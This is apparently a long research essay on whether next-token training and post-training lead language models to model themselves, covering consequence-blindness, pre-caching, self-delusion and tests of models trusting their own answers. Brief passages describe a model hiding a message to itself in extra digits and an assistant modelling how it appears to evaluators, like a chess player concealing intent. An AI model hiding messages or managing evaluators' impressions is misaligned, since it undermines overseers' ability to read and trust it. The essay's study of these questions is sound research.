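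*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines training as passive if someone else selects the data and the learner does not gather it. This reply does not fully address passivity in that sense, because even if a model had written half the web, its training would still be passive as long as its developers decided which pages to use. A toddler who keeps dropping a spoon from a high chair is choosing her own data. A language model comes closer to this when it searches the web, because its query determines what it reads next.

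Animals and AI systems also learn in a different order. Pezzulo and colleagues write mainly about robots, whose control systems often build on language models. Developers train these systems on a huge fixed dataset before letting them interact with the world, usually for a much shorter time. Animals start with movement. The roundworm *C. elegans* has fewer than 400 neurons, and when researchers held a worm still, its neurons kept cycling through the patterns for crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues interpret this as a minimal model of the worm's own movements, with little information about its surroundings. A base model contains a great deal of information about the world but may contain none about its own actions.

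The two sides are closer on this point than they appear, and neither has shown that interaction has to come first. Filan asked why the loop isn't already closed in ordinary use, since every token a model writes becomes part of its next input. Kulveit replied that in a sense it is, but that the experience is like a short-term memory that never gets stored, because the weights don't change. He added that a model's deepest assumptions come from pretraining, where there is no loop, and that it may be hard to learn about causes properly later. He called this a very speculative guess. Pezzulo and colleagues think it is unclear whether mostly passive training will run into fundamental limits, and they allow that active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some things, such as space.

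The objection's point about purpose is less relevant to self-models. *The Missing Reward* (2025) argues that current AI cannot form, evaluate and adapt its own objectives, and that neither could proposed systems that learn mainly from experience. That may be right, but a system without its own objectives can still need to know what it caused, like the factory robot that filters out its own vibration.

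### What has changed since 2023

When Kulveit and his co-authors wrote, feedback through deployment was slow and rare. *The Artificial Self* describes AI systems as increasingly trained on text from other AI systems and on the culture that grows out of it. It predicts that some confusions will fade as a result, such as models claiming to have made a hidden choice that they never made, or to have learned something from personal experience. If these confusions do fade, it will be hard to tell whether that is because models have started to track what they do or because they were trained on enough accurate accounts of how language models work.

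The larger change is in post-training, where models now learn extensively from their own text through reinforcement learning. Kulveit and colleagues knew of this kind of training but counted it as only a minimal version of the loop because it included nothing from deployment. By their own measures, however, the loop can be very tight, because the model learns from its output soon after producing it, when its weights have barely changed, and its own text makes up much of the data. Whether the loop runs in a laboratory or in deployment shouldn't matter much for forming a self-model. But reinforcement learning favours outputs that score well, whether or not they make the next input easier to predict. A self-model that developed this way would therefore not confirm the original argument, which was about reducing prediction error.

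*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* (2026) updates the argument, claiming that post-training and the software around a model teach it to treat its outputs as actions. It also proposes a social reason for a self-model, using the example of a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees the opponent miss it. The player makes the next move quickly and casually, because a long pause might alert the opponent. This requires the player to model how they look to the opponent. An assistant that people evaluate might similarly do better if it represents what they expect of it. The essay acknowledges that this account still lacks a full mathematical model.

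Pretraining has changed less. In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues still described the dominant approach as largely passive and listed continual learning among the unsolved problems. The tightest of the three routes is therefore still not a standard part of training.

The argument leaves open whether training rewards its last two steps. Feedback may give a model the chance to learn about itself without making that knowledge useful for prediction. When a model trains on finished text, any influence its predecessors had on that text is already in the past. It is also unclear what would confirm the argument, since a model can output "I am ChatGPT" just by repeating what chatbots usually say. Better evidence would be a model that gives less weight to a statement because it generated the statement itself, or that selects its words because of the reply they will bring.

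## Whether predicting a fixed text corpus rewards a self-model

The feedback argument needs a loop, and a model in pretraining has none. The simplest view of pretraining is therefore that it gives a network no reason to represent itself. The argument for this view runs as follows:

1. Other people wrote the training text before training began, and nothing the model outputs changes it.
2. At each position, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, after the real earlier tokens.
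3. So no part of the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, depends on what the model's outputs would cause.
4. So training does not reward the model for representing its own influence.

The mathematics is short. Let x₁, x₂, … be the tokens of a text x drawn from the corpus D, and let θ be the network's weights. The loss and its gradient are

L(θ) = −E_{x∼D} Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

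∇L(θ) = −E_{x∼D} Σₜ ∇ log p_θ(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

The average is over texts in D, which doesn't depend on θ. If it did, changing the weights would also change which texts turned up, and the gradient would have an extra term:

E_{x∼D_θ} [ℓ_θ(x) ∇ log D_θ(x)]

Here ℓ_θ(x) is the loss on text x, and D_θ(x) is the probability that x appears. The extra term would favour weights that make hard-to-predict texts rarer, but it is zero when the corpus is fixed.

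In the opening section's example, the model gave "all" a probability of 0.44 and "that" a probability of 0.08, and the text continued with "all". Training raises the model's score for "all" in proportion to 0.56, the difference between its probability and 1, and lowers the score for "that" in proportion to 0.08. The calculation doesn't include what would have followed if the model had written "that".

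### Three meanings of "myopic"

Researchers often describe this kind of training as myopic. In *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2023) distinguishes three meanings of the word. A myopic model could be one that doesn't consider the future, one that uses all its computation for the next prediction and none for later ones, or one that doesn't take the effects of its own outputs into account, which janus calls consequence-blindness. Of these, pretraining on human text encourages only consequence-blindness. Even a model that used all its computation for the next token would sometimes have to look ahead. For example, predicting a chess move is easier after working out how the opponent could reply.

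In a reply to janus, Caspar Oesterheld illustrates consequence-blindness with a toy model that predicts z₁ and then z₂. During training, it receives the true z₁ before it predicts z₂. Suppose z₂ is always 0 when z₁ is 0, but is hard to predict when z₁ is 1. Giving z₁ = 0 a higher probability doesn't reduce the training loss on z₂, because the true values still come from the data. For example, let z₁ be 0 half the time, and let z₂ have an average loss of 3 when z₁ is 1. A model that gives z₁ = 0 its correct probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on z₁ and 1.5 on z₂. Raising that probability to 0.9 increases the loss on z₁ to 1.20 and leaves the loss on z₂ at 1.5. If the model generated z₁ itself, the same change would cut the average surprise of z₂ to 0.3, but the training loss doesn't include this reduction.

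Oesterheld also considers a model that hides a message to itself. The model has to output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, which is easier to compute if the ninth, 34, is available. It could pass the 34 along by writing 55.0000000000034. Training removes the extra digits, because they make the first prediction worse and the next step receives the true "55" whatever the model wrote.

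The argument is sound within its scope. It also covers source tracking, because a network that never receives its own output as input has no need to distinguish it from other text. But the argument only concerns what training rewards, so a self-model could still arise as a by-product. It also allows for any self-representation that helps the model predict text it cannot change. There are four places to look for one.

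### Preparing for later tokens

Most language models are transformers. At every token, a transformer computes layers of numbers called hidden states, and a mechanism called attention lets later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones. The loss on a later token therefore also shapes the computation at earlier tokens. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, write this out. Leaving aside a constant factor, the gradient for one text is

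∇L = Σᵢ [∇_{θᵢ} ℓᵢ + Σ_{j>i} ∇_{θᵢ} ℓⱼ]

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the prediction made at position i, and θᵢ stands for the weights as the network uses them at that position. The term in ℓᵢ improves the prediction made there. The terms in ℓⱼ improve what position i leaves behind for later positions. For example, janus points out that when a model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

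Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) describe two possible reasons for such preparation, pre-caching and breadcrumbs, in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the network computes something for later positions that is no use for the current prediction. With breadcrumbs, whatever helps the current prediction happens to help later ones too. To tell these apart, they trained networks without the terms in which j is greater than i. These networks could still read their earlier hidden states, but training no longer shaped those states for later use.

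The first experiment used an artificial task that rewards computing values before they are needed. At each position, the network receives a random number x and a switch. Usually it only has to output x, but when the switch is on, it has to output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers. A two-layer network can do this easily if it computes each sine as the number arrives, but has great difficulty if it leaves all ten until the end. With the switch on one per cent of the time, ordinary training reached a loss of 0.096, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Training without the later terms reached only 1.10. The ordinarily trained network computed the sines in advance even though about 90 per cent of them were never needed.

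Results on real text were different. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on passages of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 without the later terms. A version that could not use earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without any pre-caching. Another network, trained purely to predict the next token using hidden states from the ordinary model, had a loss of 3.26. Preparing for later tokens therefore raised the ordinary model's loss on its current predictions by only about 0.02. In a separate set of models with up to 2.8 billion weights, the gap between ordinary training and training without the later terms grew with model size.

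Size is only part of the explanation, though. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny networks on simple children's stories and found a much larger gap, between losses of 2.53 and 3.29. The networks learned basic grammar equally well either way. Pre-caching seemed to matter for more complex properties, such as how far into the story a passage came.

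Rofin and colleagues identify another source of apparently useless information. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature learned because it helps at one position can also appear where it doesn't help. They found both effects in a network trained on Othello moves, which represented even squares that made no difference to the next legal move. In Gemma 2, a larger language model, the features most useful for predicting several tokens ahead tended not to be the ones with the largest effects on later positions. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

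Monea and colleagues give each token two processing steps, one that stores information for later and one that makes the prediction. This lowered the loss at all five model sizes they tried, up to 1.7 billion weights. Some of the gain came from the extra computation, but the loss was still about 0.02 lower than in a version with the same number of steps that didn't separate the two tasks. Storing information for later therefore seems to compete with prediction, but only mildly.

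### How far ahead models plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for plans inside trained models. They counted information about a future word as a plan only if it caused the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that lead up to it. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an" because "accountant" is coming. Their largest model, with 14 billion weights, usually did, and switching off its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. The smallest models always chose "a".

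The same models planned much less when they completed rhyming couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen altered the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, but the words before it did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan, since a model that has not anticipated "accountant" is still given the correct "an" from the text during training. Their main results come from models that had also been post-trained, so pretraining alone may not account for even this much planning.

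Finding information about a future word in a model's hidden states is also weak evidence that the model uses that information. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break in the largest models of three families. Replacing those states with ones from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in any other model, including one with 70 billion weights. The other models kept relying on the rhyming word itself. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) finds that networks carry information about distant tokens when their training task requires it, and otherwise carry information mainly about the next few tokens.

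Pre-caching does occur, but it doesn't require a self-model. A worker on an assembly line can drill a hole needed at a later station without knowing that the station exists, as long as an engineer has marked where to drill. Similarly, training adjusts both the computation that stores information and the computation that reads it, so neither has to represent the other. The stored information also travels through hidden states rather than the model's words, so pre-caching doesn't show that the model represents the effects of those words.

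Pretraining does provide features that self-prediction can use. For example, a feature that helps predict the word "accountant" in another writer's text during pretraining also helps predict the model's own use of the word when the model generates text. Pretraining rewards the prediction whether or not the network represents whose word it is.

### Predicting people who plan

Much of the training text comes from people who want something. A network can more easily predict the next line of a negotiation if it represents what the buyer wants, what she has already offered and how she expects the seller to react. Perhaps a network that learns to predict agents also comes to model itself as one.

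In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a person is harder than being one. Suppose a web page lists the product of two large primes, followed by the primes. The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model predicting the text from left to right has to factorise the product. The model also has to work out which mistakes people will make, though people make them without trying. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. He concludes that it would be surprising if such systems ended up thinking like humans.

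In the discussion of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one critic replied that what the loss would ideally favour is very weak evidence of what a limited network will do. A later reviewer objected that the post shows only that the training task is prediction, not whether the trained network works by imitation or simulation. Yudkowsky explained that he was answering people who think a system trained on human text cannot become more capable than the humans who wrote it. His argument succeeds against that claim, but it doesn't show how a network makes its predictions.

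A schoolchild who forgets to carry might write 27 + 15 = 32. A network could predict this by running the child's faulty procedure, which requires only a model of the child. Or it could calculate 42 and then predict 32, which requires keeping the true answer separate from what this author will write. Keeping them separate doesn't require a boundary between self and other, because the network can represent 42 as the correct answer without representing it as its own answer.

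People may predict others partly by imagining what they themselves would do. A base model cannot start that way, because it has no earlier planning ability to draw on. It developed any planning ability it has by learning to predict people who plan, and it uses what it learned about predicting other agents to produce behaviour when it generates text. If it writes a character who asks "Which box?" to learn where the key is, the plan belongs to the character. According to janus, a consequence-blind model that predicts power-seeking people will produce power-seeking actions, but the power is for the simulated person, not the model.

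This gives considerable support to an influence model and to source tracking, but for authors in general. To predict dialogue well, a model has to represent that questions bring answers, and that a speaker who has just made a guess will not usually treat it as new information. These representations can help determine the model's outputs when it generates text, so it may behave much as if it had a model of itself as an agent. But representing that it is now one of the authors would not have lowered its loss on text that others wrote.

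### Knowing its own limits

The best prediction for a given text depends on what the network making it can compute. Suppose a network has to predict a digit in the middle of a long multiplication, and its internal calculation gets this digit right 60 per cent of the time. If it assigns its answer a probability of 0.99 and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits, its average loss is 2.73 nats. If it assigns its answer a probability of 0.60 instead, the loss falls to 1.55 nats. A network that always got the digit right would do best with a probability close to 1.

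This is a push in the sense described in the opening section, because information about the network's own reliability lowers the loss on fixed text. The no-incentive argument doesn't rule it out, because the information is about what the network can compute, not what its outputs cause.

It is less clear that the network has to represent itself to get this benefit. It could learn to spread its probabilities on long multiplications without representing that the uncertainty comes from its own weakness at arithmetic. Using a signal from the calculation itself, such as disagreement between two internal methods, would be closer to self-knowledge. Training would reward either solution, and the simpler first one may be enough in most cases.

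G. and Lindsey provide some evidence of a signal that depends on the model's own performance. They generated text with a base model at different temperatures, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. As the text went on, the entropy of the model's predictions fell at low temperatures, which produce few surprises, and rose at a high temperature. They could also read the surprise of the latest token from the model's hidden states. Surprise is relative to the model's own earlier predictions, so a model that represents it has a running record of how well it has been predicting. This record would be useful for predicting human text, because a string of surprises is a reason to be less confident about the next word.

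The record of surprise may still be mainly about the writer, since a poem is harder to predict than a tax form and surprise indicates which one the network is reading. The record also doesn't amount to self-recognition, because the base model was about as uncertain when reading its own text as when reading other models' text. This route best supports a narrow relative of self-prediction, in which the network estimates how accurate it will be rather than what it will do.

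### Reading about language models

The corpus also contains research papers, news stories and forum posts about language models. A network that learns to predict these texts learns what language models are, who makes them and what they tend to get wrong. This knowledge directly helps the network describe itself, but a different kind of system could learn it just as well.

Self-knowledge could slightly improve a network's predictions. For example, a network that could detect that it often miscounts the letters in a word might be slightly better at predicting a sentence about language models making this mistake. But such sentences are a tiny part of the corpus, and the network could learn about the mistake from other articles, so any push toward a self-model is probably very small. The push might be stronger if the corpus includes text written by language models, because the network could resemble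 the models that wrote it.

According to janus, larger models often go further and become aware that they are language models generating text, perhaps because the text gradually drifts away from anything in the corpus. A sceptic in the discussion of *How LLMs are and are not myopic* asked for a reproducible demonstration. Another participant answered that many users of base models had noticed the effect and that researchers were trying to measure it. A later comment asked for an update and objected that training penalises a claim to be a language model unless the corpus contains such claims. Since then, transcripts in which chatbots introduce themselves have become common on the web, so a base model that makes this claim may only be continuing a familiar kind of text.

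## Treating one's own outputs as evidence or as interventions

In pretraining, a network can safely treat each token as evidence about what its writer knew. If it does the same with text it generated, it will treat its own guesses as facts. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls this mistake self-delusion and derives a rule that avoids it. The rule applies only to tokens the model produced, so it requires tracking the source of each token.

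### Conditioning and intervening

In *Causal Machine Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) explain the distinction behind the rule with a farmer's sprinkler. The season affects both the rain and how long the sprinkler runs. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can therefore infer something about the season and the rain, which is called conditioning on the sprinkler. Someone who switches it on learns nothing about either, though the pavement gets just as slippery. This is an intervention, which researchers write as do(sprinkler on). An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes but leaves its effects in place.

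### The prize and the frog

In Ortega and colleagues' example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what she knew beforehand.

Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box that the player opens. Then

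P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2

P(a | θ) = 1 if a = θ, and 0 otherwise.

As a predictor, the model works perfectly. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once she opens box 1, Bayes' rule gives

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The model therefore predicts a prize with certainty, and it is right every time, because the expert knew.

Now the model plays in the expert's place. It samples a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it picks box 1. That choice enters its input in the same form as the expert's choices did, so the model makes the same calculation and again predicts a prize with certainty, but this time it is wrong in half of all games. If it had picked box 2, it would have been equally certain that the prize was there.

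The mistake is in the factor P(a | θ). The prize's location determined the expert's choice but had no influence on the coin. If the choice is an intervention, its probability is some number q that is the same wherever the prize is, so it cancels:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2.

This answer depends on how the game works as well as on the frequencies in the records. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the choice came first and determined where the prize was, an intervention on the choice would settle the prize's location. Imagine an assistant who waits for the player to choose a box and then slips the prize into it. The records would look exactly the same, but now the model would be right to expect a prize from any box it chose. An action of one's own is no evidence about its usual causes, but it can be excellent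 evidence about its effects. (It may also be evidence about what similar agents will do.)

### The general rule

Most interactions continue after the first choice, and the player sees some result o. The two ways of updating are then

conditioning: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

intervening: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "in proportion to". The likelihood of the model's own action drops out. The action still appears in the last factor, because the meaning of a result depends on what the player did to get it. A model that follows the rule learns from the results of its actions, and learns nothing from having taken them. Ortega and colleagues compare this to the efference copy that lets the brain discount self-produced touch.

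A language model's actions and observations are both tokens. Suppose a user writes the first word, the model generates the second and the user writes the third. To predict the fourth, the model should use the user's two words as evidence about what the user knows or wants, and its own word only as context for the user's reply. *Shaking the foundations* opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that fails to do this. It says that cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the food is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

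The size of the error is easier to see in a gambling problem known as a bandit. Ortega and colleagues built a version with a five-armed machine, in which the best arm pays out 75 per cent of the time and each of the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows the best arm pulls it 60 per cent of the time and each other arm 10 per cent. The model has to imitate her without knowing which arm is best.

When the expert pulls an arm, the odds that it is the best arm, relative to any other given arm, rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. A payout multiplies those odds by 3, and a loss divides them by 3. A model that conditions on its own pulls applies both factors, so a losing pull doubles the odds and raises the probability that the arm is best from 0.20 to 0.33. A model that treats the pull as an intervention updates only on the loss, and its probability falls to 0.08.

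Ortega and colleagues show three games of twenty pulls for each method. The conditioning model settled on the best arm in only one game. In another, it pulled a bad arm nineteen times, although that arm paid out only five times. The intervening model tried more arms at first, and in all three games it chose the best arm for at least four of the last five pulls.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, ran the same problem for 2,000 steps with many combinations of expert errors and misleading feedback. The intervening learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The conditioning learner sometimes matched the expert and sometimes kept repeating its first random choice, and a slight change in the settings could turn one outcome into the other. The change is so abrupt because a learner stuck on a bad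 arm escapes only if the losses outweigh, on average, the boost from its own pulls. With the payouts above, that requires an expert who picks the best arm less than about 30 per cent of the time. Swamy and colleagues did find that less reliable experts made the problem rarer. They also connect it to an older observation from self-driving cars, where models that receive a record of their recent steering or braking tend to repeat it.

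### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method, counterfactual teaching, that produces the correct rule. At each step, the model predicts what the expert would do and samples its own action from that prediction. The model's action enters the history and determines what happens next. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, then reveals what she would have done, and the model trains on her action with the usual cross-entropy loss. The method is counterfactual because nobody takes the expert's action, which serves only as a training target. The model learns to predict results by training in the ordinary way on what actually happened.

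The proof relies on the same cancellation as the prize game. Let h be a history of actions and results produced in this way. The probability of h together with the hidden fact θ is

P(θ, h) = P(θ) × ∏ₜ π(aₜ | earlier history) × P(oₜ | θ, history so far)

where π gives the model's own action probabilities. The model never saw θ, so each π term is the same for every value of θ and cancels when one computes the probability of θ given h. Only the results remain as evidence, as the intervention rule requires. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's predictions match the true frequencies in its training data. In this data, the true frequencies of the expert's answers are the ones that the rule gives.

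The network therefore needs no concept of causation to learn the rule. Training uses the usual loss and changes only who produces the history. A model that became certain of box 1 after picking it at random would incur a high loss whenever the expert named box 2, so training would remove that certainty.

Developers usually have only recordings of experts. If the model picks box 2 in a game where the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording does not show what was in box 2. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because in that game the prize was in box 2. No recording contains a frog, so a larger dataset or network makes no difference. Recordings of a knowledgeable expert are also identical to recordings from the game with the helpful assistant, where the correct answer is 1 instead of 1/2. To tell the two games apart, a learner needs assumptions about the hidden facts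 or a chance to try actions itself. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a related result. If the hidden fact doesn't affect how the situation unfolds, expert data alone is useless for imitation, but it becomes useful again if the learner also receives rewards.

Web text is also a recording, but it includes wrong guesses, so a network can learn from it that a guess is weak evidence. The impossibility result therefore doesn't show that self-delusion is unavoidable for a pretrained language model. To use what it has learned, though, the model has to treat its own output as a guess, even when it has written that output in the style of someone who knows.

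### What an informed teacher cannot show

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, show that training a language model to imitate a better-informed writer can make it worse at mathematical reasoning. They gave a reasoning model with seven billion parameters some mathematics problems together with their solutions, and had it write out its reasoning. Its answers were far shorter than those it wrote without the solutions, and used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" about 9 times per answer instead of about 182. They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 of these answers, all correct. The model's score on a competition exam, taken without solutions, fell from 54.8 to 20.2 per cent. When they instead fine-tuned it on 800 correct answers that it had written without seeing the solutions, it scored 51.0 per cent.

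Kim and colleagues found that the problem persisted with on-policy training, even though the student then writes its own answers and the informed teacher only comments on them. When the teacher was given the full solution, the same model's score on that exam fell by about 40 per cent.

Part of the reason may be that such a teacher never shows the student when to gather information. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, under one common form of the loss, the best possible student matches the average of the teacher's predictions over everything the teacher might know. Counterfactual teaching has the same target. Suppose the prize game also let a player pay a small fee to look inside a box first. The expert would never pay, because she already knows where the prize is, so an average over experts never pays either. The student learns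 correct beliefs about where the prize is but never sees anyone pay to look. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of these training methods, calls the resulting shortfall an "imitation gap". Source tracking corrects a model's inferences from its own past actions, but to act well, the model also needs to learn when to gather information.

### Learning from its own failures

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can lose most of its delusion without an expert, by training on the results of its own actions. The paper uses a game in which a padlock has fifteen switches that start in random positions. A player flips one switch per turn, and the lock opens when all fifteen match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the other five change. The experts in the training data know the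 whole code and never flip a wrong switch.

A small transformer trained on these games can learn the ten fixed digits but has to guess the others. It also learns that the lock opens after a player flips the last switches, so it predicts success even when it has flipped them by guessing. Douglas and colleagues measured this delusion as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for success and the true ones, and got 1.3863. A model that gave success a probability of 1 when the true probability was 1/4 would get the same score.

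They then had the model play, labelled the games in which the lock stayed shut as failures, and fine-tuned the model on the results. The delusion measure dropped to 0.1773. The model's success at finding the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. A model trained only on random play succeeded 0.05 per cent of the time, so nearly all the skill came from the experts. The model mainly learned from its own games how little its flips revealed about the code.

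But the fine-tuning data contained only the model's own games. The network could have lowered its loss by learning to ignore the last five flips, whoever made them. That would remove the delusion without the model tracking who made each flip, and it would make the model worse at predicting experts. A better test would mix the model's own games with experts' games and check whether the model still uses an expert's flips as evidence while discounting its own. Conversation is more like this mixed case, since a model has to learn from what the user writes but not from its own guesses.

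### Predicting its own competence

Douglas and colleagues describe a different error, which they call predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model is wrong about who will make the later moves. It chooses its first move as if a less competent player would take over.

Their example is a three-round game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. The best strategy is to pick three diamonds.

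Suppose a model trains on games by players who choose at random. To make it play well, its developers put a marker for "win" at the start of the input, so that it predicts the moves of players who won. Out of 800 random games, 400 start with a diamond, and 100 of those continue with two more diamonds and win. The other 400 start with a heart, and 200 of them win. A diamond comes first in 100 of the 300 wins, so the model starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time.

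After a first diamond, though, the model always continues correctly, because every winner who started that way did. Its chance of winning from there is 1, whereas the random players' chance was 1/4. Yet its opening move depends on their chance of winning rather than its own.

Now the model plays, and the developers retrain it on the games it wins. Out of 900 games, it starts 300 with a diamond and wins them all. It starts the other 600 with a heart and wins 300. Half of its wins start with a diamond, so the retrained model starts with a diamond half of the time. Douglas and colleagues give only the initial probability of 1/3, but the later values follow from their retraining formula.

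| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins after a diamond | Wins after a heart | Wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model trained on them, aiming to win | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After one retraining | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| After three | 4/5 | 1 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

Each retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining of this kind converges on optimal play in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, as long as the original players make every possible move at least some of the time and each retraining is exact. In the limit, predicting a winner's moves gives the same answer as predicting the model's own moves.

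The improvement comes from a statistic about the model itself. Few players who started with a diamond in the original data went on to win, but in the model's own games every player who started that way won. The retrained model's opening move therefore reflects how well it will play later, so in this limited sense it now predicts its own competence.

Douglas and colleagues tested the idea on tic-tac-toe. They trained a small transformer on all 255,168 possible games, had it aim to win against an opponent who moved at random, and fine-tuned it twice on 10,000 of its own games. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, its average score rose from 0.71 to 0.82 and then 0.83 when it moved first. When it moved second, its score rose from 0.62 to 0.68 after the first round of fine-tuning and stayed there after the second. Its measured incoherence when moving first fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose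 to 4.63. This doesn't contradict the proof, which establishes a fall only in the limit. But the incoherence result leaves open whether the scores rose because the model came to expect better play from itself or just because it had practised against this opponent.

### How much of a self-model the rule requires

These results show why a predictor that acts should track sources, but it is less clear whether it should also have a fuller model of itself.

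Source tracking helps only when a model guesses a fact that its input doesn't contain and that later input doesn't soon reveal. When a player can see which box holds the prize, conditioning and intervening give the same prediction. The same is true when a model summarises a document in its prompt, because the document already contains the relevant facts. Ortega and colleagues add that the difference is small whenever later observations are informative enough, and that self-delusion may therefore matter little in many areas. In the hospital form from the opening section, a guess of "AB" does no harm once a laboratory result appears further down.

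A label for each token's source may also be enough. Ortega and colleagues recommend treating a token and its self-generated version as two different symbols. The markers that separate turns in a chat already work as such labels. A network could learn that words after the assistant's marker give no new information about the user's life, much as it learns that words inside quotation marks may not express the author's opinion. It would then track sources without representing that the assistant is itself. The network would also discount another model's words if a developer put them after the assistant's marker. Post-trained models do seem to use more than the label, since G. and Lindsey found that the assistant's formatting and the model's authorship of a text each separately lowered the model's uncertainty.

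The label fails when a model's earlier output depended on something the model can no longer see. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 over several lines and writes 408, and the system then deletes the working to save space. If the model treated 408 only as an intervention, it would discard a good answer. The cancellation in the proof assumes that each action depended only on the history that is still visible. Here the answer also depended on the deleted working, so it is evidence about what that working showed. A guessed blood type and a calculated product can both follow the same marker, even though the product deserves much more trust. To tell them apart, a model has to represent what information it had when it wrote each one. This is a better reason for a predictor to model itself than the prize game provides, and it applies to many long-running agents that lose their earlier notes.

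The three-cards game is weaker support. The entire policy fits in a small table of probabilities, and retraining only changes the entries. The entries come to reflect the policy's own competence, but the table doesn't represent whose competence it is. If the model sees only its own games, "I will finish this well" and "players finish this well" predict the same results. Their predictions would differ only if the model also had to predict weaker players.

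### Tests on full-scale language models

The experiments so far used small models and artificial games. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues come closest to testing the rule on ordinary language models. They asked a model which of two latitudes was correct for a city and recorded its confidence. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Sometimes they added advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy.

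The first answer was a sample from the model's own probabilities, so showing it to the model added no new information about the city. But in Gemma 3 12B, the main model in the study, showing the answer raised confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when shown its first answer and 32.5 per cent when the answer was hidden. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their first answers when shown them.

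Kumaran and colleagues ruled out simple copying of the visible answer. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced the model's answer with the wrong one, and the model switched away from it 74.5 per cent of the time. In another experiment, they told the model that the visible answer came from a different model of similar size. The effect of seeing the answer then disappeared, with changes of mind at 33.2 per cent when it was visible and 31.3 per cent when it was hidden.

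This is source tracking as defined in the opening section, because the same token led to different inferences depending on its supposed source. But under the intervention rule, the model's own guess should add nothing, and an answer from another model with similar training should add something. Gemma did the opposite, giving extra weight to its own answer and almost none to the other model's. One explanation is that people in the training text usually stand by what they have said, so a model that continues a conversation does the same. A model can therefore distinguish its own words from other people's for reasons unrelated to avoiding self-delusion.

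*Who Flips?* (2026) found a similar result with arguments. It presented models with an argument against their answer and varied only whether a short clause attributed the argument to the model's own earlier output. All seven models gave up their answers more often with the attribution, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, though the difference was less than one point for two of them.

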